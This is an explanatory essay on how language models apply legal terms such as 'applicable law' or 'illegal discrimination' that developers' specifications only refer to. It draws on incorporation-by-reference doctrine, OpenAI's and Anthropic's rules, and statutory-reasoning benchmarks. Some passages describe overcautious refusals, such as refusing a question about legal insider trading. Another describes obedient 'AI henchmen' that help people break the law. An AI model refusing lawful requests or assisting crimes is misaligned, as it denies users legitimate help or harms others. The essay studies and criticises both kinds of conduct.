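# Can Language Models Reliably Apply Legal Categories That Their Rules Only Refer To?

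## What it means for a rule to refer to the law

Incorporation by reference means making an outside text part of a document by pointing to it instead of copying it. Legislatures, regulators and private parties have long drafted this way, and several companies that build large language models now do too. They publish documents on how their models should behave, and some of the rules in those documents depend on "applicable law" or on whether an act is "illegal". The content of these rules is in statutes and court decisions that the company did not write and the document does not reproduce, so the model has to supply it.

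A lease shows this device in a simple form. Suppose a lease contains the sentence "The tenant shall comply with the house rules." The rules are posted in the lobby and not copied into the lease, but a tenant who breaks the rule against drying laundry on the balcony has still broken the lease. If the landlord changes the rules in the second year to ban bicycles from the hallway, the sentence leaves open whether the ban binds the tenant. It would if the parties had written "the house rules as amended from time to time", but not if they had written "the house rules as posted on 1 March 2026".

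### Static and dynamic reference

A static reference is to an outside text as it stood on a given date, while a dynamic reference is to the text as amended from time to time. Legal systems differ on which a drafter may use. Section 18.1 of the Government of Canada's *Statutory Instruments Act* (1985) lets a regulator choose either, though a document that the regulator wrote itself can usually be incorporated only as it stood on a fixed date. An interest rate or price index from the Bank of Canada or Statistics Canada may be incorporated as it varies over time. Under the Act, nobody is liable for breaching an incorporated text that was not accessible to them at the time.

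American federal agencies have no such choice. Under section 51.1(f) of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), incorporating a publication covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved, not later amendments or revisions. An agency that wants the new edition must therefore amend its regulation, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Most incorporated publications are technical standards, such as a private engineering society's specification for a valve or a ladder. The agency must give the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, according to the current text of *What is the proper language of incorporation?* in the eCFR. The eCFR shows no amendment to title 1 between December 2022 and August 2026.

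Agencies often fail to update the standards their rules incorporate. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), a rule that revised the approval procedure, records one commenter's estimate that two-thirds of the incorporated standards dated from 1995 or earlier. The Office did not dispute the figure, but replied that it had no power to amend another agency's regulations or to decide that a newer edition of a standard served the same purpose as the old one. Between 1979 and 1982 it had approved incorporations one year at a time to force a regular review, but it abandoned this as impractical. Commenters also pointed out that incorporated standards refer to further standards, which a reader may need in order to comply. The Office approves only the standard that the regulation names. Statutes also define words by referring to other statutes, so a reader may need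 to consult several texts.

The federal rule on publications works because it makes the drafter state a date. Many references in statutes carry no date, and courts then have to decide what the legislature meant. The leading recent American case is *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2019. A 1945 statute gives international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits that foreign governments enjoy. That immunity was nearly absolute in 1945, but in 1976 Congress allowed some suits against foreign states over their commercial activities. Farmers and fishermen from Gujarat, in India, sued the International Finance Corporation, a lending arm of the World Bank, over pollution from a coal-fired power plant it had helped to finance. The corporation claimed the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945, but the Court held, by seven votes to one, that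 it had only the immunity they have now.

Chief Justice Roberts rested the decision partly on a canon, a rule of thumb that courts use to interpret statutes. Under this canon, a reference to a general subject is dynamic and includes the law on that subject as it stands whenever the question comes up, while a reference to a particular statute, by title or section number, is static and includes only the statute as it stood when the legislature made the reference. The canon doesn't apply if there are signs that the legislature meant otherwise. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that the words alone could not settle the matter and would have kept the older immunity because of the statute's history and purpose.

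Under the canon, "applicable law" is a general reference, so its meaning changes as the law changes. A rule that named one anti-discrimination statute by title would be a harder case, and the answer would depend on the jurisdiction. Under the United Kingdom's Interpretation Act 1978, one Act's reference to another enactment means that enactment as amended, unless a contrary intention appears. This is the opposite of the canon's default for a named statute. Neither default binds anyone reading a company's document about its own model. The company can say which version of the law it means, and if it does not, the model must rely on the ordinary sense of the words.

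A dynamic reference may also point to a law that is no longer in force. *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013), a post on a blog about California corporate law, cites section 25018 of the state's Corporations Code, which still defined the federal Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 almost eight years after Congress had repealed it.

### The delegation objection

The long-standing objection to dynamic reference is that it delegates lawmaking to another body. When a state's income tax adopts the federal definition of income, every change Congress makes to that definition also changes the state's tax, without a vote by the state's legislators. The law professor Michael Dorf (2008), in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, gives this example and the reverse case of the federal Assimilative Crimes Act, which applies a state's criminal law on federal land inside that state.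 Dorf grants that the practice is common because it saves effort, can produce better rules and helps governments coordinate, but delegating lawmaking power is still a loss for a democracy.

The usual reply is that the legislature can take the reference back. If Congress changes the definition of income in a foolish way, the state can write its own. Dorf argues that the harder a reference is to revoke, in law or in practice, the closer it comes to giving up sovereignty, and that the worst cases are treaties under which nations give power to a supranational body and cannot easily take it back. Dorf concludes that procedure can ease these concerns but that they cannot be dismissed.

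American courts disagree about whether a legislature may adopt federal law that does not exist yet. Many state courts have read their constitutions as forbidding it. The Supreme Court of Ohio allowed it in *State v. Gill* (1992). The defendant argued that a criminal statute unlawfully passed Ohio's legislative power to Congress by incorporating later versions of a federal law. The court started from a strong presumption that statutes are constitutional and rejected his argument.

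The objection loses most of its constitutional force when applied to a company's rules about its own model, since the company can rewrite them whenever it likes and no electorate has lost a vote. The practical problem remains that whoever writes "applicable law" does not know what the rule will require next year, or in a country whose law they have never read. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitutional Problems Raised by Domestic Convictions for Foreign Crimes*, a polemic against the Lacey Act, describes how bad this can get for people. The Act is an American statute that makes it an offence to trade in wildlife or plants taken in breach of foreign law, even if that law is hard to find or does not exist in English. The foreign law may even be a constitutional clause, which local courts may read quite differently from its wording. An importer who wants to obey has to find the text, translate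 it and learn how that country's courts understand it. A language model told to respect applicable law has much the same job for any country its users live in.

### What a model has to get right

A specification is a document that states how a model should behave, which the developer uses to train or steer the model. Some developers call theirs a constitution. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, sets out what a specification should include under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. A system prompt is text that a developer gives the model before a conversation begins. The model reads its system prompt every time, but it may never see the specification itself,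 because some developers use that document only to shape the model's behaviour in training. Such a model has to rely on what it learned in training for both the rule and whatever the rule refers to.

Chan's main concern is detail. For example, a principle against helping people obtain chemical or nuclear weapons doesn't specify whether the model may give general facts about them. Chan argues that the code requires developers to settle such points where they matter for serious risks. Referring to the law is an easy way to add detail, because a two-word phrase brings in definitions, exceptions and decades of case law. The model then has to apply all this, a task with five parts.

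Take a landlord in Sacramento who asks a model to write an advertisement for a flat and to include the words "no Section 8", which means no tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. The model's specification tells it not to help with illegal discrimination. To follow that rule it must:

1. Notice that a legal category is in play. A legal category is a class of acts, things or people whose limits the law sets, such as "protected characteristic". Nothing in the landlord's request mentions the law, and "no Section 8" looks like a term about payment.
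2. Choose the jurisdiction. The federal Fair Housing Act does not list a tenant's source of income among its protected characteristics. California's housing law does. A model that answered with the law of some other state would be guilty of jurisdictional drift, the error of applying the law of a different place from the one whose law governs the case.
3. Obtain the text in force. California rewrote its definition of source of income with effect from January 2020, so that it now covers vouchers. A model that works from the earlier wording makes an outdated-law error.
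4. Interpret the text. The earlier definition covered income paid to a tenant or to a tenant's representative, and a California appeal court held in 2010 that vouchers fell outside it, because the housing authority pays the landlord. Few lay readers would have guessed that from the words "source of income". Some legal words leave their application unsettled even for judges.
5. Apply it to the facts. Most legal categories have elements, conditions that must all be met, and many have exceptions. California lets an owner who takes a single lodger into their own house turn people away on grounds that would otherwise be illegal, but the owner still may not advertise the preference. The model has to see that this landlord wants an advertisement. A model that skips the elements, and calls a request illegal only because it is unkind, has fallen into scope drift.

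Small error rates add up over five steps. If the steps are independent and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all five right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 90% accuracy per step, that falls to 59%. To get all five right 95% of the time, the model would need about 99% accuracy on each step.

Independence means that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, and there is little reason to expect that. A case from a small country with few statutes online is probably hard at every step, so errors will tend to occur in the same cases, leaving more of the others without any. If all the errors fell in the same 5% of cases, the model would get everything right in the other 95%. If no two errors fell in the same case, 25% of cases would contain an error and the model would get everything right in 75%. The true figure for a model that is right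 95% of the time at each step lies between those limits, and 77% is near the bottom of the range.

Multiplying the 95% rates doesn't require the steps to be independent if each rate is the success rate in cases where all the earlier steps went right. An experimenter who gives the model the correct statute and asks only for a verdict measures something close to this for the last two steps, but learns nothing about the first three. A model can also reach the right verdict despite making a mistake. A repealed version of a statute often gives the same result as the current one, and a model that has to answer yes or no will sometimes be right by luck. The share of correct verdicts can therefore be higher than the share of cases in which the model followed the law correctly.

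### Precision, recall and base rates

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of errors a model makes. Suppose a platform uses a model to find illegal posts. Recall is the share of illegal posts that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are illegal. The false-positive rate is the share of legal posts that the model flags, and the base rate is the share of all posts that are illegal.

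Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts and a base rate of 4%, so that 400 are illegal and 9,600 are legal. With a recall of 85%, the model flags 340 of the illegal posts and misses 60. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 480 legal posts. Its precision is therefore 340 out of 820, or about 41%, and if the platform deletes every flagged post, most of the posts it deletes will be legal. The model still classifies 9,460 of the 10,000 posts correctly, but this accuracy of 94.6% is lower than the 96% that a program would score by never flagging anything.

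The low precision comes from the base rate as much as from the model. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Researchers often build test sets in which about half the examples are illegal, since rare cases are expensive to collect. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the model would have a precision of 94% on such a set and 15% on a platform where 1% of posts are illegal. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate of 4% without losing recall, the model would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.4%, or from 480 wrongly flagged posts to fewer than 40.

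## Where published specifications rely on legal categories, and why

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish the two best-known model specifications. Both specifications use legal terms and leave most of them undefined. OpenAI has a general rule that its model must obey the law. Anthropic mostly treats the law as one consideration among many and makes it decisive on only a few subjects.

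### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, had a rule headed "Comply with applicable laws", which barred the model from promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity. In February 2025 OpenAI replaced the document with a much longer one and narrowed this rule to the model's own conduct, such as producing illegal content. A separate rule covered helping users break the law. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* puts compliance with the law first in its list of "platform" rules, which neither users nor the developers who build products on the model could override.

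In the edition of 27 October 2025, which had different wording again, OpenAI (2025) told the model to "operate within applicable legal constraints", including local law where OpenAI offers the model locally. The rule also had a new rank, the system level, which is one step below the highest level, called root. Nothing in a conversation can override a root-level rule. OpenAI can change a system-level rule by sending the model a system message, but developers and users cannot change it.

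OpenAI had a system level because it thought some rules should vary with the product and the user, for instance with the user's age. Local law varies in much the same way, and OpenAI could use a system message to adapt its model to one country's publishing restrictions. But the rule against helping users with "illicit behavior" was at the root level, so OpenAI could not use a system message to make the model help with fraud.

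OpenAI wrote only that the applicable law may depend on context, such as the jurisdictions where the developer and the user are. The clause gave no priority to either jurisdiction when the two differ.

Most of the clause was about laws that force the model to leave something out. If local law required an omission that the Model Spec did not, the model had to say so in every affected response, giving the type of information removed and the reason without revealing the content. It also had to mark anything that the law made it add. Suppose a court has banned reporting on a trial, and a user in that country asks what a witness said. The model would answer what it could and add that it had left out testimony because of a court order. To do this, the model must know why it is withholding something. If it refuses a question because the topic is distasteful but blames the law, it also misinforms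 the user about the law.

The duty to follow local law was also subject to OpenAI's "red-line principles", a short list of public commitments. One was that OpenAI's models should never be used to facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. When these principles required it, the model had to provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse a request, regardless of local law.

OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since then. Its *Model Release Notes* record revisions on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. In the August revision, OpenAI clarified how its models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and removed guidance written for older models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision, dated 29 October 2026, in which OpenAI reorganised the whole text around underlying values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI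 rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor. The red lines had not changed and the ranking of instructions was fundamentally the same, but OpenAI's account of what root-level rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law and the exposure of private information, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this change is bad. It also makes the model's knowledge of the law more important, since OpenAI now gives legality as a main reason for the rules that nobody can override.

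### Claude's constitution

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's specification, *Claude's Constitution*, as an account of the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude, with a crucial role in training. It relies less on rules than the Model Spec does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 revision widened the gap.

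The constitution's most specific legal references are in its rules protecting users from operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. An operator may restrict what Claude does, such as limiting it to cooking questions, but may not turn it against users. Claude should refuse to facilitate illegal action against users, whatever the operator's instructions. Anthropic's examples are unauthorised data collection and other breaches of privacy, illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics, and violations of consumer protection law.

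An operator that sells subscriptions online might instruct Claude to tell customers that they can cancel only by telephone. In California, Claude would then be helping to break a consumer protection law, because the state's automatic renewal law requires businesses to let people who signed up online cancel online. The US Federal Trade Commission had adopted a similar rule for the whole country, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, shortly before businesses had to comply. The same instruction may therefore be lawful in another state. The phrase "consumer protection law" doesn't include any of these details.

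The word "illegal" in "illegal discrimination" matters too, because most discrimination is lawful. A cinema that sells cheaper tickets to students treats people differently by occupation, and few legal systems prohibit this. There is also no single list of protected characteristics. The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 names nine. American federal law has separate lists for separate subjects, so having children at home is a protected characteristic when someone rents a flat but not when they apply for a job.

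For most other requests, Anthropic has Claude weigh the law against other considerations. The constitution lists the rule of law among many values that can conflict, including creative expression, privacy, personal autonomy and the protection of vulnerable people. If a user asks for advice on sleeping overnight on a beach where a local by-law forbids camping, the by-law is a reason for caution that other reasons may outweigh. A legal mistake therefore does less damage than it would under a firm prohibition. If Claude wrongly believes that camping on a beach is illegal, it may add a needless warning, whereas a rule against helping with anything illegal would make it refuse.

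Anthropic also sets seven hard constraints that Claude must never break, whatever the arguments. One prohibits generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a legal category in many countries, though not always under that name.

### Other companies' rules

Several other organisations use similar wording, though often in different types of document. In 2025 xAI added a safety instruction to Grok's published system prompt not to assist users who are clearly trying to engage in criminal activity. Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app say that Gemini should not produce statements advocating discrimination on the basis of a "legally protected characteristic". Like Anthropic's clause, this wording leaves the list of characteristics to the law.

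Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 governs the conduct of people who download the model, not the model's own conduct. It forbids unlawful discrimination in employment, credit and housing, as well as using Llama for activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting weapons, which it cites by name. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, similarly set rules for customers. They state that they are "no substitute for legal requirements", so a customer can follow every rule in the policy and still break the law.

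The industry consortium MLCommons runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark that scores models on how they respond to prompts in twelve hazard categories. Several categories take their names from criminal or civil law, such as violent crimes, defamation and intellectual property. Assessors in different places need to give the same answer the same mark, so benchmark designers have a strong reason to define such terms themselves.

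Microsoft joined the companies that publish specifications in September 2026, when it released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page draft focuses on keeping humans in control of very capable systems, and Microsoft intends it to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to Revell's (2026) *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

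### Four kinds of reference

References to the law in these documents differ in how much law they bring in and in who can change what they mean.

| Kind of reference | Example | Who can change its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The whole law | "Applicable laws" in the Model Spec | Every legislature and court whose law applies |
| A named legal category | Illegal discrimination in Claude's constitution | Legislatures and courts, in one field of law |
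| A legal word with the developer's own meaning | "Protected groups" in the Model Spec | The developer |
| A legal status | A designated terrorist organisation | The authority that keeps the list |

A specification that refers only to the law as a whole doesn't indicate which laws might be relevant. Suppose a user asks for help with a raffle to raise money for a school roof. Many places require a licence for some raffles, but neither the request nor the specification mentions gambling law, so the model can identify the problem only if it already associates raffles with regulated gambling. A named category makes this easier. The term "illegal discrimination", for example, at least points a model dealing with a letting agent towards housing law.

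A named category can also mislead, because people often use its name loosely. In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 text, a user types only "legal insider trading". The good answer explains that company directors may lawfully buy and sell shares in their own company if they follow the disclosure rules. The bad answer is a refusal that describes insider trading as illegal and unethical. A model that gives the bad answer is relying on the category's reputation instead of its legal meaning, which is scope drift.

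In the third kind of reference, a developer borrows a word from the law and then defines it. OpenAI forbids hateful content aimed at "protected groups", and adds in brackets race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, followed by "etc." The list makes clear, without reference to a statute, that race is covered. But the "etc." leaves the list open, and OpenAI's examples show only roughly where it ends. In one example, a professor who asks for jokes about being short and bald should get them, because those traits are not protected. In another, a roommate advertisement, being a parent is not protected either. Local law may differ. For a trait that no example covers, such as caste or veteran status, the model has to choose between the everyday sense of "protected" and a particular jurisdiction's legal definition.

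Llama Guard 3, a program that Meta released in 2024 to screen conversations for the MLCommons hazards, has a complete definition of this type. It counts a response as defamation if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Courts use more complicated tests, which vary by country. In England, a defendant who argues that a statement is true has to prove it, while someone who sues in the United States over a matter of public concern usually has to prove that the statement is false. Meta's definition omits these rules, so a model can apply it identically in both countries, but the result doesn't establish whether the statement is unlawful.

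A legal status is the simplest reference to interpret, because an authority has already made the decision and published it. The Model Spec includes two in its sample answers. In one, the model calls the Islamic State a designated terrorist organisation. In the other, a user asks whether the Ebola virus is on the American list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under strict controls, and the model replies that it is in the top tier. Neither answer requires legal reasoning, but both require the current list. Lists also differ between countries. The United States removed Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the group that had overthrown Syria's government, from its list of foreign terrorist organisations in July 2025. The United Kingdom did not remove it from its own list until that October, so in the months between, the correct answer depended on the country.

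OpenAI uses these statuses as facts, but its prohibitions do not depend on them. Its rule on extremism covers any agenda that promotes violence, so a recruitment leaflet for an armed group is forbidden even if no government has listed the group. The rule therefore still works when a list is outdated, but OpenAI has to decide what counts as extremist.

### Spelling out the rule

A developer can spell out what is prohibited instead of pointing to the law, as the Model Spec does for sexual content involving minors. Its root-level rule says the model must not introduce such content, elaborate on it, endorse it, justify it or suggest other ways to get it, and it covers fiction as well as real children. An exception allows non-graphic discussion for education and non-graphic references in someone's account of abuse they suffered. In OpenAI's example, a user requests a story about a pupil and a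 teacher, and the model should decline and offer to write about the psychological and legal consequences instead.

Anthropic's hard constraint uses the term CSAM without defining it. Everyone agrees on the central cases, but laws differ on others. The US federal definition of child pornography covers only visual depictions, though obscenity law may still apply to a written story. Canada's criminal code includes some written material. A model that had only the legal term would need to choose between these definitions before answering a request for such a story. OpenAI's wording avoids the need for this choice. Anthropic instead intends its hard constraints for flagrant cases and leaves doubtful ones to Claude's broader judgement about harm, which would rule out such a story without any legal analysis.

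*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives OpenAI's general case for writing explicit rules. Such rules can make up for a model's limited intelligence, though the company thinks this matters less as models improve. They also help because the model has access only to the conversation, which rarely reveals the user's situation or intentions, and greater intelligence does not solve that problem. A specific rule replaces many separate judgements with one, which makes the results more uniform. It also gives the public something definite to criticise and lets people tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or a policy.

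All these reasons count against using a legal term without explaining it. To know what "applicable laws" will stop the model from doing in Kenya, a reader must learn Kenyan law and then guess whether the model has learned it too. People already complain that these documents are inaccessible. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, argues in an article presented in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic thinks its constitution is inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version that suits the public better.

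OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to fill it in. In a legal system, courts supply those rulings, and a specification that uses a legal term brings in the rulings on that term, which may number in the thousands. However, courts made those rulings after the event, for example when deciding whether a landlord owed a tenant damages. The model has to decide whether to write the landlord's advertisement in the first place, often without information about how the landlord will use it.

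Developers may also have more detailed rules than they publish. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, and the October 2025 version mentions "detailed policies" that can contain root-level instructions. A legal term left undefined in the public text may therefore be defined at length internally. Outsiders who test a model against the law cannot always tell whether it gave a wrong answer because it misread the statute or because it correctly followed a private policy.

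### Legitimacy and unjust laws

The most ambitious reason for a developer to point to the law, despite these drawbacks, is that the law is a more legitimate guide for a model than the developer's own opinions. John Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, argues that nobody can write down human values completely enough to direct an AI system, but that lawmaking and legal interpretation already turn those values into usable directions. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who held power in the past, but still considers it the most legitimate statement of a society's values that a machine could learn from, because citizens can help make and change it.

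Companies also have reason to refer to the law because doing so leaves some moral questions to parliaments and courts. OpenAI, for example, does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions for everyone.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Law-Following AI* by considering how AI agents could help people break the law. They define an agent as a system that can do anything at a computer that a human expert can, which includes committing many crimes. Someone who wants to commit a large crime today usually needs helpers, who may refuse because they fear prison or have a conscience. An agent that simply obeyed would remove this check. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen" and worry most about governments using them. They propose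 that developers build agents to be loyal only within the law, so that an agent refuses any order that would be illegal for a human to carry out.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) places this idea in a wider research programme with three aims: AI systems should comply with the content of legal rules made through legitimate institutions, developers should borrow the law's methods of interpretation, and they should use legal concepts as models for trust and cooperation between AI systems and people. The clauses in published specifications mostly belong to the first aim. The second could help even with rules that never mention the law, because courts have long experience of reading vague instructions in light of their purpose.

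The obvious objection is that some laws are unjust. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 let officials order bystanders to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and punished anyone who hid them. More than sixty countries still criminalise consensual sex between adults of the same sex. A model that followed "applicable local law" without exception would refuse to help a gay man in one of these countries arrange to meet his partner. The argument from legitimacy is also weakest where citizens have no say in the law, and those places often have the worst laws.

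O'Keefe and colleagues reduce the problem by limiting their claim to high-stakes settings, where they argue for strict obedience to a broad set of requirements such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. OpenAI's October 2025 text instead made local law subject to the red lines. Anthropic wants Claude's own ethics to serve as a backstop, as a human professional's conscience does, in case the law permits something terrible or changes for the worse.

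Each of these answers gives up part of the original advantage, because the developer or the model has to decide which laws belong to the core, or which local law crosses a red line. Under the argument from legitimacy, neither was supposed to make such decisions. The approach is still useful, since a developer who follows most laws and publishes the exceptions makes far fewer moral decisions for other people than one who starts from nothing. But the model now has to identify the law and recognise when it should not count, and a mistake in either can produce the wrong answer.

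The number of laws creates a practical difficulty. American federal statutes contain several thousand crimes, before counting state law and regulations, and people break minor rules every day without anyone minding. Police and prosecutors use discretion about which violations to pursue. A model that enforced every rule it knew against every user would be stricter than legal systems are in practice, even if all the rules were just. Weighing the rule of law against other values, as Anthropic does, allows discretion that a literal reading of "comply with applicable laws" rules out.

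### Brevity and the legal minimum

A legal reference is also short. Nay compares the writer of rules for an AI system to the parties to a contract, who cannot foresee everything that will happen between them. The law deals with this partly through standards such as "reasonable care", whose meaning courts have worked out over many cases, and a developer can use the same words.

Relying on legal categories excludes only conduct that the law forbids, and much harmful conduct is legal. Flattering a lonely person into dropping their friends is rarely a crime. OpenAI forbids its model to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, although in most democracies the user could lawfully write that letter. It also forbids slurs against protected groups, even in the United States, where the constitution protects most hateful speech from punishment. If OpenAI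 had written only "comply with applicable laws", its model would have had no reason to refuse either request.

The objection has little force against existing specifications because no major developer treats the law as sufficient. Anthropic says expressly that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude's support for checks and balances should not depend on the law requiring them. Developers include legal clauses to set a minimum beneath their other rules.

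Combining the two makes a model's performance harder to measure. A model that refuses to write a slur in Texas may be applying OpenAI's rule correctly, or it may wrongly believe that the slur is a crime. A tester can distinguish these cases only if the model gives its reason or if the tester separately asks it whether the act is legal.

### Automatic updating and tests of intent

The third advantage of a dynamic reference is that it changes with the law, so the developer doesn't have to update it. A developer that kept its own list of protected characteristics could not keep up with every relevant amendment in every country where it has users, even if it revised its text several times a year, as OpenAI has.

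Legislatures, however, update the law with humans in mind. Many offences depend on what the accused knew or meant. Fraud requires intent to deceive, and theft usually requires intent to keep someone else's property. The model has to apply these tests both to the user it is helping and to itself.

A model can judge a user's intentions only from what the user types. OpenAI's rule is that the model should refuse when the user reveals an illicit purpose and otherwise assume good intentions. For example, if a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should answer that it is about 4.2 cubic metres. If the user asks for help building that bomb and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse, even though anyone can look up the formula. The model should not decide whether to help by asking users what they intend, presumably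 because a bomber would lie.

This rule is wider than the criminal law on accomplices. Under American federal law, a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if they intend to help it succeed. A hardware shop that sells a crowbar to a burglar is not an accomplice merely because burglars sometimes buy crowbars. OpenAI's word "facilitate" does not require that intent, so a model can break the rule without wanting the burglary to succeed. Someone who tested the model against the law on accomplices would therefore find many refusals that the law does not require, most of which OpenAI would have intended.

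The question is harder when the model itself acts, for example by sending emails or moving money. If fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a language model has no intentions in the legal sense, then nothing it does alone can be fraud, and a rule against breaking the law would not prohibit any of its actions as fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues would address this by placing legal duties directly on AI agents and by asking whether an act would be illegal if a human did it. That test still requires assuming a state of mind for the imagined human. A person who sends a customer a false delivery date may be lying or may have misread the calendar, and only the lie could be fraud.

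In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) suggest two ways for the law to avoid searching for an AI system's mental state. It can presume that the system intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can hold the people who build and use the system to an objective standard of care. They are concerned with those people's liability, but a model could use the same presumption to check its own plans. It would check whether a customer would foreseeably be deceived, rather than whether it meant to deceive anyone. A developer who wants this would have to write it into the specification, because the fraud statutes that "applicable laws" refers to still depend on what the defendant intended.

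## How accurately models apply a statute they are given

Models are most likely to apply a legal category correctly when they are given the text of the law and the governing jurisdiction, and the meaning of the text is not in dispute. Researchers have often tested models under roughly these conditions, mainly with tax law, court procedure and criminal codes. Most of these tests measure only whether the model can interpret a provision and apply it to the facts.

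### Applying a rule element by element

American federal courts can hear a lawsuit that involves only state law if the opposing parties are citizens of different states and the amount in dispute exceeds $75,000, not counting interest and costs. Lawyers call this power diversity jurisdiction, and section 1332 of title 28 of the United States Code sets its two elements.

Suppose that Ana, from Oregon, sues Ben, from Idaho. She wants $45,000 for a broken contract, $30,000 for damage to her van and $2,000 in interest for the delay. To decide whether a federal court can hear the case, a model must:

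1. Find each party's citizenship. A person is a citizen of the state where they live and intend to stay. Ana is a citizen of Oregon and Ben of Idaho, so the first element holds.
2. Work out which sums count. One plaintiff may add together all her claims against one defendant, which gives $75,000. The interest does not count.
3. Compare the total with the threshold. $75,000 does not exceed $75,000, so the second element fails.
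4. Combine the results. One element has failed, so the court has no diversity jurisdiction. If Ana had asked for one dollar more, it would have.

Models have made mistakes even when comparing an amount with a threshold. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a Mistral model that gave the minimum as $75,000 instead of $75,000.01, although its prompt included the word "exceeds".

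A small change in the facts can alter the result at any step. If Ben had only moved to Idaho to study and planned to return to Oregon, he would probably still be a citizen of Oregon, and Ana could not use diversity jurisdiction however much she claimed. Extra parties also mean more pairs of plaintiffs and defendants to compare. In a test case from *Chain of Logic* (2024), Sophia from Arkansas sues Benjamin from Hawaii and Noah from Arkansas for $24,000. The first element fails because Sophia and Noah are from the same state, and the sum is also too small.

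Even for a rule as mechanical as diversity jurisdiction, the text of the statute doesn't contain all the law a model needs. The rule that one shared state is enough to defeat diversity jurisdiction does not appear in the words of section 1332. The Supreme Court read it into an earlier version of the statute in 1806, and courts also developed the rules on adding claims together. The prompt in *Chain of Logic* contains a summary of the law that requires "complete diversity", so the model doesn't need to know the 1806 decision, as it would if it had only the statute.

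Definitions add further steps. Under section 1332, a company is a citizen of every state that has incorporated it and of the state where it has its principal place of business. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of BusinessMart, which sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida and has its headquarters in California. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it, so BusinessMart's is in California. A model that chose Texas because of the sales would wrongly find that Texan customers cannot sue BusinessMart in federal court and that Californian customers can. The section also defines "States" to include Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia.

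Statutes sometimes define a term in a different section from the one that uses it. Section 3301 of the American tax code, for example, imposes unemployment tax on every "employer", but section 3306 defines the term. That definition depends on the words "wages" and "employment", which have long definitions of their own, with exceptions. A model must follow all these references before it can determine whether a family that pays a babysitter owes the tax.

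### Early tests: SARA and LegalBench

In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced SARA (Statutory Reasoning Assessment), a test built around links of this kind. They simplified nine sections of the federal tax code so that the sections referred only to one another, and wrote 376 short cases. The question is whether a provision applies in 276 of the cases and how much tax someone owes in the other 100.

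Holzenberger and colleagues translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, to confirm that every answer follows from the text. The Prolog program answered every question correctly. Language models from 2020 scored about 50% on the yes-or-no questions, no better than guessing, and giving them the statute did not improve their scores.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, gave GPT-3 100 of the yes-or-no questions. It got 71 right with the statute in the prompt and at most 57 without it. Some of its mistakes came after correct reasoning. In one case, it worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother but placed her under the subparagraph for fathers and mothers instead of the next one, which covered stepparents.

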